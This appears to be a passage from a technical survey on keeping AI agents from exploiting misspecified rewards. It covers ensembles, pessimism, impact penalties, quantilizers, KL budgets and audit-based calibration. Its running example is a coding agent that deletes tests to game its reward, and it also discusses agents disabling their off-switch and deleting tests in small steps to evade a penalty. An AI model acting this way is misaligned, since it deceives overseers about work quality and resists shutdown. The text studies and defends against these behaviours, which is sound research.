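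An agent can apply the same penalty when it selects among sampled answers. Maximizing proxy reward minus λχ² gives each answer a density ratio of

max( 0, (score − cutoff)/(2λ) ).

The ratio rises linearly with the score, not exponentially as under KL. In the coding example, a cutoff of 1 gives the max-min policy that deletes the tests 12 percent of the time. Drawing more samples brings the agent closer to that policy without making deletion more common.

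Best-of-n has no such fixed target, so its worst-case losses grow with the number of draws, as *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?* proves. A fixed target avoids this growth but also limits the benefit of extra computation, as Hsu, Lei and Chen found with their chi-squared rule.

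## Pessimistic estimates, requests for help and impact penalties

A rule that anchors an agent to a base policy penalizes plans that people seldom choose, so it penalizes an ingenious repair as much as deleting the tests. An agent can instead judge a plan's risk by how uncertain its score is, whether it would do something unprecedented, or how much it would change what the agent could do afterward.

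### Subtracting uncertainty from the score

The simplest pessimistic rule lowers each plan's score by a multiple of its estimated uncertainty. *From Curiosity to Caution* (2026), which applies the rule to best-of-n sampling, ranks answers by

r̂(a) − κ · α(a),

where r̂ is the reward model's score, α estimates how uncertain that score is, and κ sets the degree of pessimism. Statisticians call such a value a *lower confidence bound*.

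Suppose the score is never wrong by more than κ · α(a). Let R be the true objective and â the plan with the highest lower bound. Then for any other plan a,

R(â) ≥ r̂(â) − κ · α(â) ≥ r̂(a) − κ · α(a) ≥ R(a) − 2κ · α(a).

The first and last steps use the limit on the error, and the middle step holds because â has the highest lower bound. The possible loss depends on how uncertain the agent is about the good plan a, not on how badly it overrates other plans. If the coding agent knows exactly what the best honest fix (plan C) is worth, the plan it chooses is certain to be worth at least 3, the value of C.

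This is max-min over an uncertainty set that contains every reward function within κ · α(a) of the estimate for each plan. The guarantee fails if the true objective lies outside that set. Deleting the tests (plan D) scores 10 but may be worth −50, so its margin κ · α should be 60. The agent prefers C once that margin exceeds 7, but still deletes the tests if it is smaller. *From Curiosity to Caution* therefore requires an α that is small for typical answers and large for unusual ones.

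### Ensembles of reward models

Most researchers estimate this uncertainty with an ensemble, according to *RewardUQ* (2026). They train several reward models, usually on the same comparisons but with different random seeds, and treat disagreement between the models as a sign of uncertainty. The following table shows how two imaginary ensembles of five models would score plan D. Every model in both ensembles gives plan C a score of 3.

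| Scores for D | Mean | Lowest | Mean minus standard deviation | Mean minus half the variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10, 10, 10, 10, −5 | 7 | −5 | 1 | −11 |
| 12, 11, 10, 9, 8 | 10 | 8 | 8.6 | 9 |

In the first ensemble, one member gives D a low score. An agent that uses the mean still deletes the tests, but an agent that uses any of the three pessimistic rules chooses C. In the second ensemble, all five members overrate D, so the agent deletes the tests whichever rule it uses.

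Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023), in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, ran the first systematic test of these rules on language models. They used the gold-model method of Gao and colleagues, with a 7-billion-parameter model in place of human judges, and flipped a quarter of its labels to imitate human disagreement. For best-of-n with up to 12,500 draws, neither the lowest score nor the mean minus half the variance led to over-optimization, but the plain mean did when the labels were noisy. Final true reward was up to 75 percent higher with ensembles than with single reward models. In reinforcement learning, the pessimistic rules reduced over-optimization, but preventing it also required a small KL penalty (weight 0.01). With a single reward model, the weight had to be 20 times larger, which noticeably lowered true reward.

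In *Helping or Herding?* (2023), Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues reached a less favorable conclusion using human preference data. They pretrained five language models at each of three sizes and fine-tuned each five times, which gave 25 reward models per task and size. The 25 were almost equally accurate on held-out comparisons. But when two models from different pretraining runs each picked the best of 16 answers, they disagreed more than half the time. Ensembles that mixed pretraining runs were the most useful. In a summarization task with the largest models, answers chosen by a single reward model beat the base policy's 85.3 percent of the time on average. An ensemble from one pretraining run raised this to 87.3 percent, and a mixed ensemble raised it to 90 percent. Averaging an ensemble's scores usually worked about as well as the pessimistic rules, and taking the lowest score was generally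 worse.

Eisenstein and colleagues also had to give their reward models a common zero, which max-min needs. Training on comparisons determines only the differences between scores, so each reward model's scores for the answers to a prompt can all be shifted by a different constant. To prevent this, they added a training term that pulls the sum of the two scores in each comparison toward zero.

### Which worst case an ensemble covers

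Taking the lowest score for each answer is more pessimistic than max-min over the members. Suppose one reward model scores two repairs at 4 and 0, another scores them at 0 and 4, and both score a third repair at 1.5. Choosing between the first two with equal probability earns 2 on average under either model, so max-min over the members selects this mixture. An agent that takes the lowest score for each repair values the first two at 0 and picks the third. Its uncertainty set includes objectives that use one model's score for one answer and another model's for a different answer.

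The other rules correspond to softer adversaries. Hahami, Zimmermann and colleagues (2026), in *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF*, derive a single pessimistic formula, which is the one for multiplier preferences with the ensemble's scores as the reference model:

−θ · ln E[ exp(−r/θ) ].

The exact formula approaches the mean score for large θ and the lowest score for small θ. At θ = 1, subtracting half the variance from the mean approximates it, but the approximation breaks down when members disagree sharply. For the first ensemble in the table, the exact formula gives −3.4, while the variance rule gives −11, which is lower than any member's score and so is no longer a worst case over the members.

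### Errors that every member shares

None of these rules can correct for an error that raises all the scores together. Eisenstein and colleagues found five changes in model outputs that every member of the ensemble wrongly rewarded. About 8 percent of the answers in their dialogue data used a list format, but after training against the ensemble the share rose to roughly 50 percent. Summaries trained for quality doubled in length and copied more of the source text. Summaries trained for factual accuracy became shorter and left out numbers, since a summary that makes fewer claims is less likely to contain a false one.

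Their explanation is that ensembles measure uncertainty well near the boundary between good and bad answers but underestimate it far from the training data. Optimization moves the policy into that distant region, where the ensemble's members can all extrapolate in the same wrong direction.

In *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment*, Monteiro Paes, Mackraz and colleagues (2026) prove the corresponding theorem for averages. Suppose designers draw n bounded reward models independently from the same training process and optimize their mean under a KL penalty. As n grows, the true reward the agent earns approaches what it would earn by optimizing the average model that the process produces, and the gap shrinks in proportion to 1/√n. The limit is right if that average model is right, but if the average model scores plan D at 10, a KL-regularized agent with λ = 2 deletes the tests 37 percent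 of the time, however many models the designers train.

The same happens with large language models that act as judges. If each judge's errors have the same variance and any two have correlation ρ, averaging n judges reduces the error as much as averaging

n / ( 1 + (n − 1) · ρ )

independent ones. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) measured an average correlation of 0.42 between leading models from different companies, about the same as the 0.40 between Gemini models. At 0.42, nine judges are worth 2.1 independent ones, and no number of judges is worth more than 2.4. This agrees with a finding cited in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models* (2026) that nine leading judges carry about two votes' worth of information.

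Better models do not remove the problem. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that errors overlap more among accurate models and among those from the same developer. Mixing leading judges with open-weight ones helps somewhat. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* found that errors overlap less between these groups than within them. But *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking* (2026) points out that an error shared by all the judges shifts the panel's mean without producing any disagreement, so finding it takes outside evidence.

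### Other measures of doubt

An agent can instead measure how far an answer lies from familiar ones. *Information-Theoretic Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF* (2025) derives such a penalty for a reward model that computes a weighted sum of an answer's features, h. Suppose the weights are wrong by an unknown vector Δ, but the mean squared error on the base policy's answers is at most B. If Σ is the covariance matrix of the features under the base policy, centered at zero, this means ΔᵀΣΔ ≤ B. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, which also gave the penalty for correlated proxies, the score can be too high by at most

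√B · √( hᵀ Σ⁻¹ h ).

With a single feature, this is √B times the number of standard deviations between the answer and the average. The rule is therefore max-min over every set of weights that fits the base policy's answers well enough. It penalizes unfamiliar answers even when all members of an ensemble would give them the same score, but only if the reward model's features for those answers are also unfamiliar. A reward model whose only input is the test report may give a deleted test suite the same features as a repaired one.

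*Uncertainty-Aware Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF* (2026) uses less compute than an ensemble by training one model to predict an interval for the reward, then calibrating the interval's width on held-out data. This calibration is most informative about answers similar to the held-out ones. If 1 percent of the held-out answers delete tests, the intervals could contain the true reward for 95 percent of answers overall and still miss it for every answer that deletes tests.

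*Uncertainty-Aware Reward Discounting for Mitigating Reward Hacking* (Singha, 2026) measures disagreement among annotators as well as among models, and discounts rewards where either is high. In grid worlds with simulated annotators, this reduced reward hacking by up to 93.6 percent. The method assumes that the size of the misspecification is at most some increasing function of the two uncertainties. This assumption fails if all the annotators like a clean report and don't notice that the tests are gone, because both uncertainties are then near zero for the plan with the largest error.

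Pessimism can also be built into the reward model. *Learning a Pessimistic Reward Model in RLHF* fine-tunes the reward model to give lower scores to policies that would exploit it. Policies trained on this reward model did better without a KL penalty than with one, the reverse of what happens with an ordinary reward model. So pessimism can replace a penalty on distance from the base policy, at least against the exploits found during fine-tuning.

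### Planning for the worst and asking for help

A reward model scores finished answers, but an agent that acts over time must also predict what its actions will lead to. *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism* (Cohen and Hutter, 2020) defines an idealized agent that is pessimistic about whole world models. Each world model predicts the observations and rewards that will follow any sequence of actions. The agent starts with a probability for each model and updates these probabilities by Bayes' rule. It then takes the most probable models, in order, until their combined probability exceeds β. For each policy, it finds the lowest expected reward under any of these models, and it follows the policy for which this value is highest.

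Suppose rewards run from 0 to 1 and plan C is worth 0.6 under every model. Deleting the tests is worth 0.9 under a model with probability 0.90, 0.5 under one with probability 0.08, and 0 under one with probability 0.02. With β = 0.85, the agent considers only the most probable model and deletes the tests. With β = 0.95, it also considers the second model. The worst case for deleting the tests is then 0.5, so the agent picks C.

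Such an agent would never explore, so it can ask a mentor to choose its next action. At each step it draws one world model and one model of the mentor at random from its current beliefs, and calculates the value that mentor would achieve in that world. It asks if this value exceeds its own worst-case value by more than a random positive amount. For example, if the mentor's value is 0.9, the agent's is 0.6, and the random amount is uniform between 0 and 2, the agent asks 15 percent of the time. It also asks whenever its worst-case value is 0.

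Cohen and Hutter prove that the agent eventually earns at least as much reward as the mentor, and that the probability of asking falls to zero. Their safety theorem concerns any event E that has never happened, such as the agent deploying code that takes down the payment system. The probability that the agent itself ever causes E for the first time is at most

(1 − β) / w(μ_E),

where μ_E is a world model that matches the real world until E happens and predicts zero reward forever after, and w(μ_E) is its prior probability. Nobody has to describe E to the agent or recognize it as bad.

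The proof resembles the argument that imitators cannot exclude strange behavior after an unprecedented event, except that here the strange hypothesis helps. Until E happens, μ_E predicts everything as well as the true model, so no evidence counts against it. If β is high enough, μ_E stays among the models the agent considers, and any action that causes E has a worst case of zero. The agent then chooses another action or, if every action has a worst case of zero, asks the mentor. If the mentor causes E and the reward stays above zero, that refutes μ_E, and the agent can learn from the precedent.

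The theorem requires the agent's list to include the true world model and, for every event the designers might care about, a version of that model. Cohen and Hutter therefore use very large lists, such as all the world models that a computer could run within given time and memory limits. Any one model on such a list may have a tiny prior probability. If w(μ_E) is one in a million, keeping the risk of E below 1 percent requires a β of at least 0.99999999. If the mentor took every action for a long initial period, models that fit the real world would gain weight, and β could be lower. But no one can run the general agent in practice, and the performance results don't show how long the agent takes to match its mentor.

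This is explicitly a max-min rule whose uncertainty set is the collection of plausible world models. It partly answers who chooses the set, since the designers supply a prior and β, and the evidence then determines which models count as plausible. However, the models predict the reward that the agent observes, which is the proxy, so matching the mentor means matching the mentor's proxy reward. The protection against a misspecified proxy comes entirely from avoiding unprecedented events.

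That is a serious limitation for the coding agent, because programmers delete tests about once in 100 attempts. After the mentor has done so a few times and received a high proxy reward, deletion has a precedent. Cohen and Hutter give a related example in which a mentor tosses a fair coin to choose between heads, which earns 1, and tails, which earns 1/2. Whatever β is, the agent chooses heads more than half the time in the long run. An observer will eventually become almost certain that the choices don't come from a fair coin, which would rarely happen if they did. A highly pessimistic agent will probably leave the last step toward this unprecedented event to the mentor, but it takes most of the earlier steps itself. A quantilizer, by contrast, limits how often the agent repeats a precedent.

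### Preserving the ability to do other things

An impact penalty leaves the designers to correct the proxy. *Conservative Agency* (Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli, 2019) treats reward design as a repeated process in which designers write a proxy, watch what the agent does and correct the proxy. A bad proxy does lasting damage only if the agent does something that makes the later correction useless, such as breaking expensive equipment. The agent should therefore preserve its ability to pursue the true objective, even though it doesn't know what that is.

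Their method, *attainable utility preservation*, uses a set of auxiliary objectives R₁ to Rₙ, which can be random. Let Qᵢ(s, a) be the discounted reward the agent could expect under Rᵢ if it took action a in state s and then did its best to maximize Rᵢ. Let ∅ be the action of doing nothing. The agent maximizes

R(s, a) − κ · Σ |Qᵢ(s, a) − Qᵢ(s, ∅)| / Σ Qᵢ(s, ∅),

where R is the proxy and κ the weight of the penalty. The denominator stops the units of the auxiliary objectives from affecting the result.

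Suppose the coding agent has three auxiliary objectives, each with an attainable value of 10 if the agent does nothing. The honest fix, C, changes each value by 0.5, for a total of 1.5 out of 30, or 0.05. Deleting the tests, D, lowers one value by 8 and changes the other two by 0.5 each, for a total of 9 out of 30, or 0.30. With a penalty weight of κ, C scores 3 − 0.05κ and D scores 10 − 0.30κ. The agent deletes the tests if κ is below 28, chooses C if κ is between 28 and 60, and does nothing if κ is above 60.

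Turner and colleagues tested five grid worlds, each with a goal that gave a reward of 1 and a side effect that the reward ignored. In the first three, the agent could push a crate irretrievably into a corner, bump into a person, or disable its own off-switch. In the last two, it could rescue a vase from a conveyor belt and then put it back, or block a pallet headed for a person. The full method succeeded in all five, using auxiliary objectives that assigned random rewards to states. It used 30 of these objectives by default, but five were enough in the crate world. Turner and colleagues take this as evidence that the ability to achieve one goal is correlated with the ability to achieve most others.

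*Avoiding Side Effects in Complex Environments* (Turner, Ratzlaff and Tadepalli, 2020) tested the method in SafeLife, a game with billions of states in which patterns of cells grow and die by simple rules. The agent earned reward for building or removing certain cells, and the researchers counted damage to green cells, which the reward ignored. The method needed only one auxiliary objective, which a small neural network had learned from random exploration. In the task with randomly appearing cells, the agent did 39 percent as much damage as an agent without the penalty and earned 11 percent more reward. In a static task with many green cells, it did 63 percent as much damage but earned less reward. A simpler penalty on any difference from the starting state often worked well in the static tasks, but an agent with that penalty usually earned no reward in the task with randomly appearing cells.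 The penalty's weight, κ, again had to be set carefully, because raising it from its default of 0.1 to 0.5 made the agent more cautious, and beyond 0.5 the agent stopped moving altogether.

### What to compare the action with

The penalty measures change, so it needs a *baseline*, a situation to compare with. If the baseline is the starting state, the agent is penalized even for changes that happen on their own, which gives it a reason to stop processes that people have set in motion. Comparing with what would have happened if the agent had never acted avoids this but creates another bad incentive. An agent rewarded for saving a vase from being smashed at the end of a conveyor belt can collect the reward, then put the vase back on the belt to reduce the penalty. Turner and colleagues therefore use a stepwise baseline, which at every step compares acting with doing nothing from that point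 on.

| Version | Crate | Person | Off-switch | Vase | Pallet |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full method | pass | pass | pass | pass | pass |
| Starting-state baseline | pass | pass | fail | pass | fail |
| Never-acted baseline | pass | pass | pass | fail | pass |
| Penalty for decreases only | pass | pass | fail | pass | pass |
| No planning ahead | pass | pass | fail | pass | pass |
| No penalty | fail | fail | fail | pass | pass |

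If an impact penalty covers only decreases in what an agent can achieve, it doesn't discourage the agent from disabling its off-switch, because an agent that avoids shutdown can achieve more of almost everything than one that is switched off. Penalizing increases as well can discourage this.

Planning ahead matters in the same world. Suppose the only auxiliary objective gives 1 for each step the agent stays on, with a discount factor of 0.996. Disabling the switch now gives an attainable value of 250. Doing nothing for one step gives 249, because an agent that wanted to stay on could disable the switch at the next step. The measured change is only 1, although disabling the switch determines whether the agent runs indefinitely or is shut off. The full method instead makes the comparison after several steps of doing nothing, which requires an accurate model of the environment.

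The stepwise baseline can penalize an agent for correcting its own mistakes. If the coding agent accidentally deploys a faulty build, doing nothing would leave the fault in place, so rolling the build back counts as a change and incurs a penalty.

The auxiliary objectives can be misspecified just as the proxy can. The penalty is also small for actions the agent can easily undo. If the agent can restore the deleted tests from version control in one step, deleting them barely changes what it can achieve, and the penalty may be no larger than for an honest fix. But the −50 in the example comes from a fault that reaches customers, which restoring the tests later does not undo. The penalty would detect this harm only if some auxiliary objective depended on the customers. Designers also have to set κ. *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (Overman and Bayati, 2026) adapts the penalty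 so that its weight rises after observed losses and falls after safe actions. This works only if someone can observe the losses and the agent has a safe default action.

The penalty can be written as a worst case. The absolute value |x| is the larger of x and −x, so the agent behaves as if an adversary could decide, for each auxiliary objective, whether the change is good or bad. The uncertainty set then consists of the proxy plus a bonus or deduction of up to κ for each normalized change in ability. Nobody believes that the true objective has this form, though, and Turner and colleagues distinguish their method from max-min because they do not assume that designers can specify a set of feasible rewards. They argue that the method helps keep later corrections possible, and they support this with experiments rather than a guarantee that holds for every objective in the set.

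### Satisficing and aspirations

Designers can also limit how much the agent tries to achieve. The economist Herbert Simon introduced satisficing, or settling for a plan that is good enough, in the 1950s to describe how people choose with limited information and time. As a safety rule, satisficing also needs a way to choose among the acceptable plans. If the coding agent chooses among the plans that score at least 3 in proportion to their probability under the base policy, it is the same as the 0.2-quantilizer, and its protection comes from the base policy.

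An *aspiration-based* agent has a target that it should neither fall short of nor exceed. If it accepts only plans that score between 2 and 4, it rejects D, the plan that deletes the tests. It then chooses between B and C in base proportions and earns 2.39 on average, whatever D is worth. This works because D's score is suspiciously high. A plan that marks the failing tests as "skipped" might score only 3, and the ceiling would not exclude it.

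A target for the average score leaves more room for error. Suppose the agent must earn an expected proxy reward of 2.5. All of these policies do so:

| Policy | Chance of D | Truth if D = −50 |
|---|---|---|
| B and C equally often | 0% | 2.50 |
| Smallest possible maximum density ratio | 1.9% | 1.33 |
| Smallest possible KL divergence from the base policy | 8.0% | −2.3 |
| Only A and D | 16.7% | −7.50 |

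The second policy is a quantilizer with q of about 0.51, and the third is a KL-regularized agent with λ of about 3.8. The target determines only how strongly each of these rules optimizes, so the agent's safety depends on how it chooses among the policies that meet the target.

Satisficing is not a max-min rule, since it involves no set of objectives and offers no guarantee about the true one. It becomes related to constraint preferences if the agent picks the plan that would still reach the target under the largest distortion of its beliefs. With a target of 2.5, plan C qualifies under any beliefs, while D qualifies only if the probability of −50 is at most 12.5 percent, so the agent picks C. With a target of 3.5, no honest fix qualifies, but D, which deletes the tests, still does if that probability is below 10.8 percent. An agent that believes the probability is 10 percent therefore picks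 D. Setting a target that honest work cannot reach can thus lead the agent to choose the plan the designers feared.

The same thing can happen partway through a project. Suppose the agent aims for a total of 5 over two tasks, and the first fix is worth only 1. If it carries the shortfall forward, it needs 4 from the second task. Always choosing C would earn 3, so it has to delete the tests with probability at least 1/7. To avoid this, designers can base the second target on what honest plans can still achieve, and accept that some projects will fall short.

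## Repeated decisions and the degree of distrust

Over a year, a coding agent makes thousands of choices and learns between them. If it follows max-min, what it learns can lead it to abandon its plan, even when it foresaw doing so.

Suppose the agent decides on Monday what to do on Tuesday. Before acting on Tuesday, it will read a setting in the repository, which is equally likely to be on or off. The agent's designers have two models of what the setting means. Under the first, deleting the tests (plan D) is worth −50 in 15 percent of cases when the setting is on and in 5 percent when it is off. Under the second, the percentages are swapped. In all other cases D is worth 10. Under both models, the overall chance of −50 is 10 percent, so on Monday D is worth 4, and the agent prefers it to the best honest fix (plan C), which is worth 3.

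On Tuesday the agent reads the setting and updates both models by Bayes' rule. D is then worth only 1 under the first model if the setting is on, or under the second model if it is off. The agent chooses C in both cases.

Since the agent can foresee this on Monday, it would give up almost a full point to delete the tests before reading the setting. An averaging agent has no reason to do this, because its estimates after the two readings average out to the estimate it started with.

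### Rectangular sets

Epstein and Schneider (2003), in *Recursive multiple-priors*, identify the sets of models for which max-min never reverses a plan in this way. They call such sets *rectangular*. Take any model's probabilities m for the next observation, any model's predictions p after one reading, and any model's predictions p′ after the other. A rectangular set must also contain the combination

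m(on) · p( · | on) + m(off) · p′( · | off).

The coding agent's set fails this test, because it has no model in which the danger is 15 percent after both readings. Adding all the missing combinations lets the overall chance of −50 range from 5 to 15 percent. The worst-case value of D on Monday is then also 1, so the agent plans to choose C and follows that plan.

With a rectangular set, the agent can plan backward from the end, taking the worst case one step at a time. Epstein and Schneider prove that max-min preferences at successive times are consistent exactly when the set is rectangular and the agent updates each model by Bayes' rule. The condition doesn't restrict what the agent believes about the next step. A set that is rectangular when information arrives in one order may not be rectangular when it arrives in another.

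The enlarged set discards knowledge the designers had. They were sure that the overall danger was 10 percent, but the agent now acts as if it could be 15 percent. The same thing happens with an urn that holds 30 red balls and 60 that are blue or green in an unknown ratio. A bet on "blue or green" wins with probability exactly 2/3. Suppose the player thinks there are between 15 and 45 blue balls and will first learn whether the ball is green. The enlarged set then lowers the bet's worst-case probability to 4/9. The worst case for "red or green" is 1/2, so she now prefers that bet, reversing her original preference. Epstein and Schneider accept that dynamic consistency is problematic in such cases, but they find it natural in most economic models, where people form beliefs one step at a time.

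### Hansen and Sargent's reply

Constraint preferences have the same problem, because the models within a fixed KL distance of a reference model do not form a rectangular set. Suppose the reference model treats the setting as irrelevant and puts the chance of −50 at 10 percent, and the adversary can choose any model within 0.001 nats of it. On Monday the adversary can raise the chance of −50 to 11.4 percent, which makes D worth 3.18, and the agent plans to delete the tests. But the divergence is an average over the two readings, so a model that matches the reference when the setting is off can diverge by 0.002 nats when it is on. That raises the chance of −50 to 12 percent and lowers the value of D to 2.83. If the agent reconsiders every model in the set on Tuesday, it chooses C.

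Rare observations make this worse. Suppose the agent sees something that the reference model gave a 1 percent chance. With a budget of 0.011 nats, the adversary can make that event almost impossible in advance. Whatever follows the event then adds almost nothing to the average divergence, so the adversary can make −50 almost certain after it.

Hansen and Sargent (2001), in *Time Inconsistency of Robust Control?*, see little appeal in letting the adversary revise the probability of something that has already happened. In their version, the agent remembers how much of the budget the original worst case left for each branch, and on Tuesday the adversary can use only that share. In the example, 0.001 nats remain after either reading, D is still worth 3.18, and the agent follows its plan. An agent with multiplier preferences doesn't need to remember a budget. Hansen and Sargent reject the rectangular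 repair for their models because the enlarged set would be too large to be useful, in effect removing the limit on divergence in later periods.

Epstein and Schneider object that the agent's choice can now depend on things that did not happen. Suppose the test files would have been read-only if the setting had been off. Deletion is then possible only when the setting is on, so the adversary puts the whole budget there, D is worth 2.83, and the agent chooses C. If deletion had been possible either way, the agent would have chosen D. Yet on Tuesday, with the setting on, the agent has the same information and options in both cases.

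Hansen and Sargent admit that their method requires commitment, but they find this no stranger than committing to a separate budget for every period. Commitment is easier for software than for people, because designers can store the remaining budget in memory. The objection still matters for oversight, because a reviewer who knows everything about the agent's current situation may be unable to predict what it will do.

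### Quantilizing one decision at a time

A quantilizer that acts repeatedly can apply its cap to each decision or to the whole sequence. Taylor illustrated the difference with two identical games. In each, the agent names a number between 0 and 1 and earns that amount, and the base policy picks numbers uniformly. With q = 0.125, an agent that quantilizes each game separately always names numbers between 0.875 and 1. The base policy has a 1 in 64 chance of doing so in both games. If the hidden cost arises only when both numbers fall in that range, the agent's expected cost is 64 times the base policy's.

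An agent that quantilizes the pair ranks pairs of numbers by their sum and samples from the top eighth, which are those that add up to at least 1.5. No pair becomes more than 8 times as likely as under the base policy, so the expected cost rises at most 8-fold. The agent earns 1.67 on average, compared with 1.875 for separate quantilization and 1 for the base policy.

In the coding example, suppose two test suites check the same payment system, and a fault reaches customers only if both are deleted. The base policy independently deletes each suite with probability 0.01.

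| Policy | Expected deletions | Chance that both suites go | Total proxy reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base policy | 0.02 | 0.01% | 3.54 |
| Quantilize the pair, q = 0.125 | 0.16 | 0.08% | 6.36 |
| Quantilize each task, q = 0.125 | 0.16 | 0.64% | 7.12 |

Both quantilizers delete equally often, but the one that treats the tasks separately is eight times as likely to delete both suites.

If each deletion did its own separate harm, quantilizing each task independently would still limit the total expected cost. That cost would be a sum of one term per task, each at most 1/q times its base value, so the total would also be at most 1/q times its base value. Taylor gives an extreme case in which the harms are not separate. A trading agent buys or sells one share every minute, and another computer happens to record the choices as zeros and ones and later runs the file as a program. Each choice has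 a base probability of one half, so an additive cost rule permits any sequence, including the code of a dangerous AI. Independent quantilization would not produce that sequence, and Taylor thought it was usually safe. Taylor left open which assumption about costs would permit independent quantilization but rule out cases like this one.

Capping the ratio over the whole sequence is safer, but it soon leaves little room for improvement as tasks are added. To keep the overall ratio below 2 across 30 separately quantilized tasks, each task needs q = 0.977, which makes the resulting policy almost the same as the base policy. Ranking whole sequences does only slightly better under the same cap.

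### A KL budget per step or for a lifetime

KL regularization involves a similar choice. The divergence between two policies over a whole sequence is the sum of the expected divergences at each step. Designers can therefore limit the agent to 0.1 nats on each of 100 tasks or to 10 nats in total.

If the tasks are identical, the two limits lead to the same policy. The agent gains the most proxy reward by spreading a total budget evenly, and it deletes the tests about 7 percent of the time. The limits differ when some opportunities are better than others. Deleting with certainty takes 4.61 nats, so under the total budget the agent can do it on the two tasks where deletion scores highest and copy the base policy on the rest. The agent that Cohen and colleagues trained to play a teacher used its budget this way, switching to silence once, early on. A limit on each step would slow such a switch,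 but it allows any total if the agent runs long enough. Designers can use both limits, but the step limit matters more when a single act could be disastrous, and the total limit matters more when harm builds up gradually.

With a fixed penalty weight λ, optimizing separate tasks jointly gives the same policy as optimizing each alone, provided the total proxy reward is the sum of the tasks' rewards. But this also means that the penalty does not guard against several tasks going wrong together. At λ = 4, the agent deletes a given suite 7.3 times as often as the base policy does, and both suites 54 times as often.

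Designers can also set a KL budget and let training find λ. *ARES* (2025), which trains models to reason about images and text, treats λ as the multiplier on a KL budget for each response. Training keeps a moving average of the measured divergence and adjusts λ to hold that average near the budget. Unlike λ, the budget doesn't depend on the scale of the reward, but designers still have to choose it.

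### Detection error probabilities

Economists, including Hansen and Sargent, choose the degree of distrust by asking which feared models the data could already have ruled out. QuantEcon's *Doubts or Variability?* explains the version that Barillas and colleagues used in 2009. For a given θ, compute the worst-case model. Then imagine a statistician who sees T observations and picks whichever of the two models makes them more likely. The *detection error probability* is

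p = ½ · Pr(picks the worst case, if the reference model is true) + ½ · Pr(picks the reference model, if the worst case is true).

At p = 0.5, the data cannot distinguish between the models, so the decision-maker's fear is hard to dismiss. If p is close to zero, the data would almost certainly have shown that the feared model was true if it were.

In that lecture the uncertain quantity is consumption growth, whose random shocks follow a standard normal distribution. The worst case shifts their mean by w standard deviations, which gives

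p = Φ( −|w| · √T / 2 ),

where Φ is the normal distribution function. With 235 quarters of postwar American data, p = 0.10 corresponds to a shift of only 0.17 standard deviations per quarter. The matching θ is about 6.0 if shocks to consumption are permanent and about 1.2 if they slowly fade. QuantEcon therefore concludes that comparisons across models should hold p or the budget η fixed and let θ vary.

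The method works for the coding agent if someone audits past deletions and records whether each was worth 10 or −50. Suppose the audits match the reference model's 10 percent and the deletions are independent.

| θ | Feared chance of −50 | Detection error, 100 audits | Detection error, 1,000 audits | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 13.0% | 32% | 7% | D |
| 100 | 16.8% | 16% | under 0.1% | C |
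| 50 | 26.9% | 1% | near 0 | C |

Suppose the designers require a feared model to have a detection error of at least 10 percent. With 100 audits they can set θ as low as about 80, and the agent chooses C. With 1,000 audits the lowest θ is about 230, and the agent deletes the tests. The agent switches at about 550 audits. A constraint agent held to the same standard needs about 2,300 audits before it accepts D, because its criterion adds no penalty back. The theory gives no particular reason to choose 10 percent, but designers can discuss a detection error more sensibly than a bare value of θ.

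Hansen and Miao (2018), in *Aversion to ambiguity and model misspecification in dynamic stochastic environments*, show that when an agent distrusts its prior over models and the penalty for distorting that prior is fixed, the agent's caution vanishes as each decision covers a shorter interval. The stakes of each decision shrink with the interval, so the adversary eventually gains too little from distorting the prior to justify the penalty. Hansen and Miao therefore make the penalty proportional to the interval. In their example, distrust of the likelihoods doesn't need this correction.

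For the coding agent, the effect could be dangerous. At θ = 100, it refuses to delete the whole test suite at once. Suppose it may instead delete a tenth of the suite at a time, and it evaluates each step separately. Each deletion is worth either 1 or −5, while a tenth of the honest fix is worth 0.3. The agent values each deletion at 0.38, so it chooses to delete, and after ten steps the tests are gone. Lowering θ to 10 makes the agent refuse again.

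### When nobody observes the true reward

Consumption data arrive every quarter, but an agent may never find out what its deletions were worth. A clean test report is as likely after a disastrous deletion as after a welcome one. Without audits, the detection error is therefore 50 percent for every feared set of odds, and the method sets no upper limit on distrust. Taken literally, it permits θ to fall to zero, at which point the agent applies max-min over the listed objectives.

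The audits also have to be independent evidence. Each audited deletion is a new case if the agent works for many teams with different wishes. But when it works for one team that either wants the tests or doesn't, a single reliable audit shows which, and auditing more deletions for that team adds no evidence.

Random audits would be wasteful here because the base policy deletes tests only once in 100 attempts, so collecting 100 deletions would mean reviewing about 10,000 plans. It is better to audit deletions, or any plans that the agent chooses much more often than the base policy does. Reviewers also make mistakes. If they misjudge one deletion in ten in either direction, the detection error at θ = 100 rises from 16 to 25 percent, and bringing it back to 16 percent takes more than twice as many audits.

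Audits can also bound k for a quantilizer, where k is the proxy's average error under the base policy. If n random audits find no errors, the designers can be 95 percent confident that the error rate is below about 3/n. If no single error can exceed 60, they can be equally confident that k is below about 180/n.

| Audits without an error | Bound on k | Best q | Guaranteed true reward |
|---|---|---|---|
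| 100 | 1.8 | 1 | −0.03 |
| 300 | 0.6 | 0.5 | 1.34 |
| 1,000 | 0.18 | 0.2 | 2.45 |

The designers must specify the largest possible error, and if they put it at 600, they need ten times as many audits. They can use the same audits to estimate r, the correlation between proxy and true reward, but the estimate is unreliable if the audits include no deletions.

Detection error is a poor basis for choosing λ, because λ limits changes in behavior, and a change can be hard to detect and still do harm. At λ = 10, an observer who saw 100 tasks would confuse the agent with the base policy about a quarter of the time. Yet if D is worth −50, the agent earns half as much as the base policy. Developers instead tend to tune λ on held-out measurements of quality. *ARMOR* (2026) trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B to its best checkpoint, just before validation performance began to fall, and then continued with a KL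 penalty toward that checkpoint. It found that the penalty was not enough to keep training stable while still improving the model. At a weight of 1.0, the penalty opposed all changes alike. Tuning λ may therefore not be enough, even in mathematics, where developers can check the answers.

### Distrust that follows the evidence

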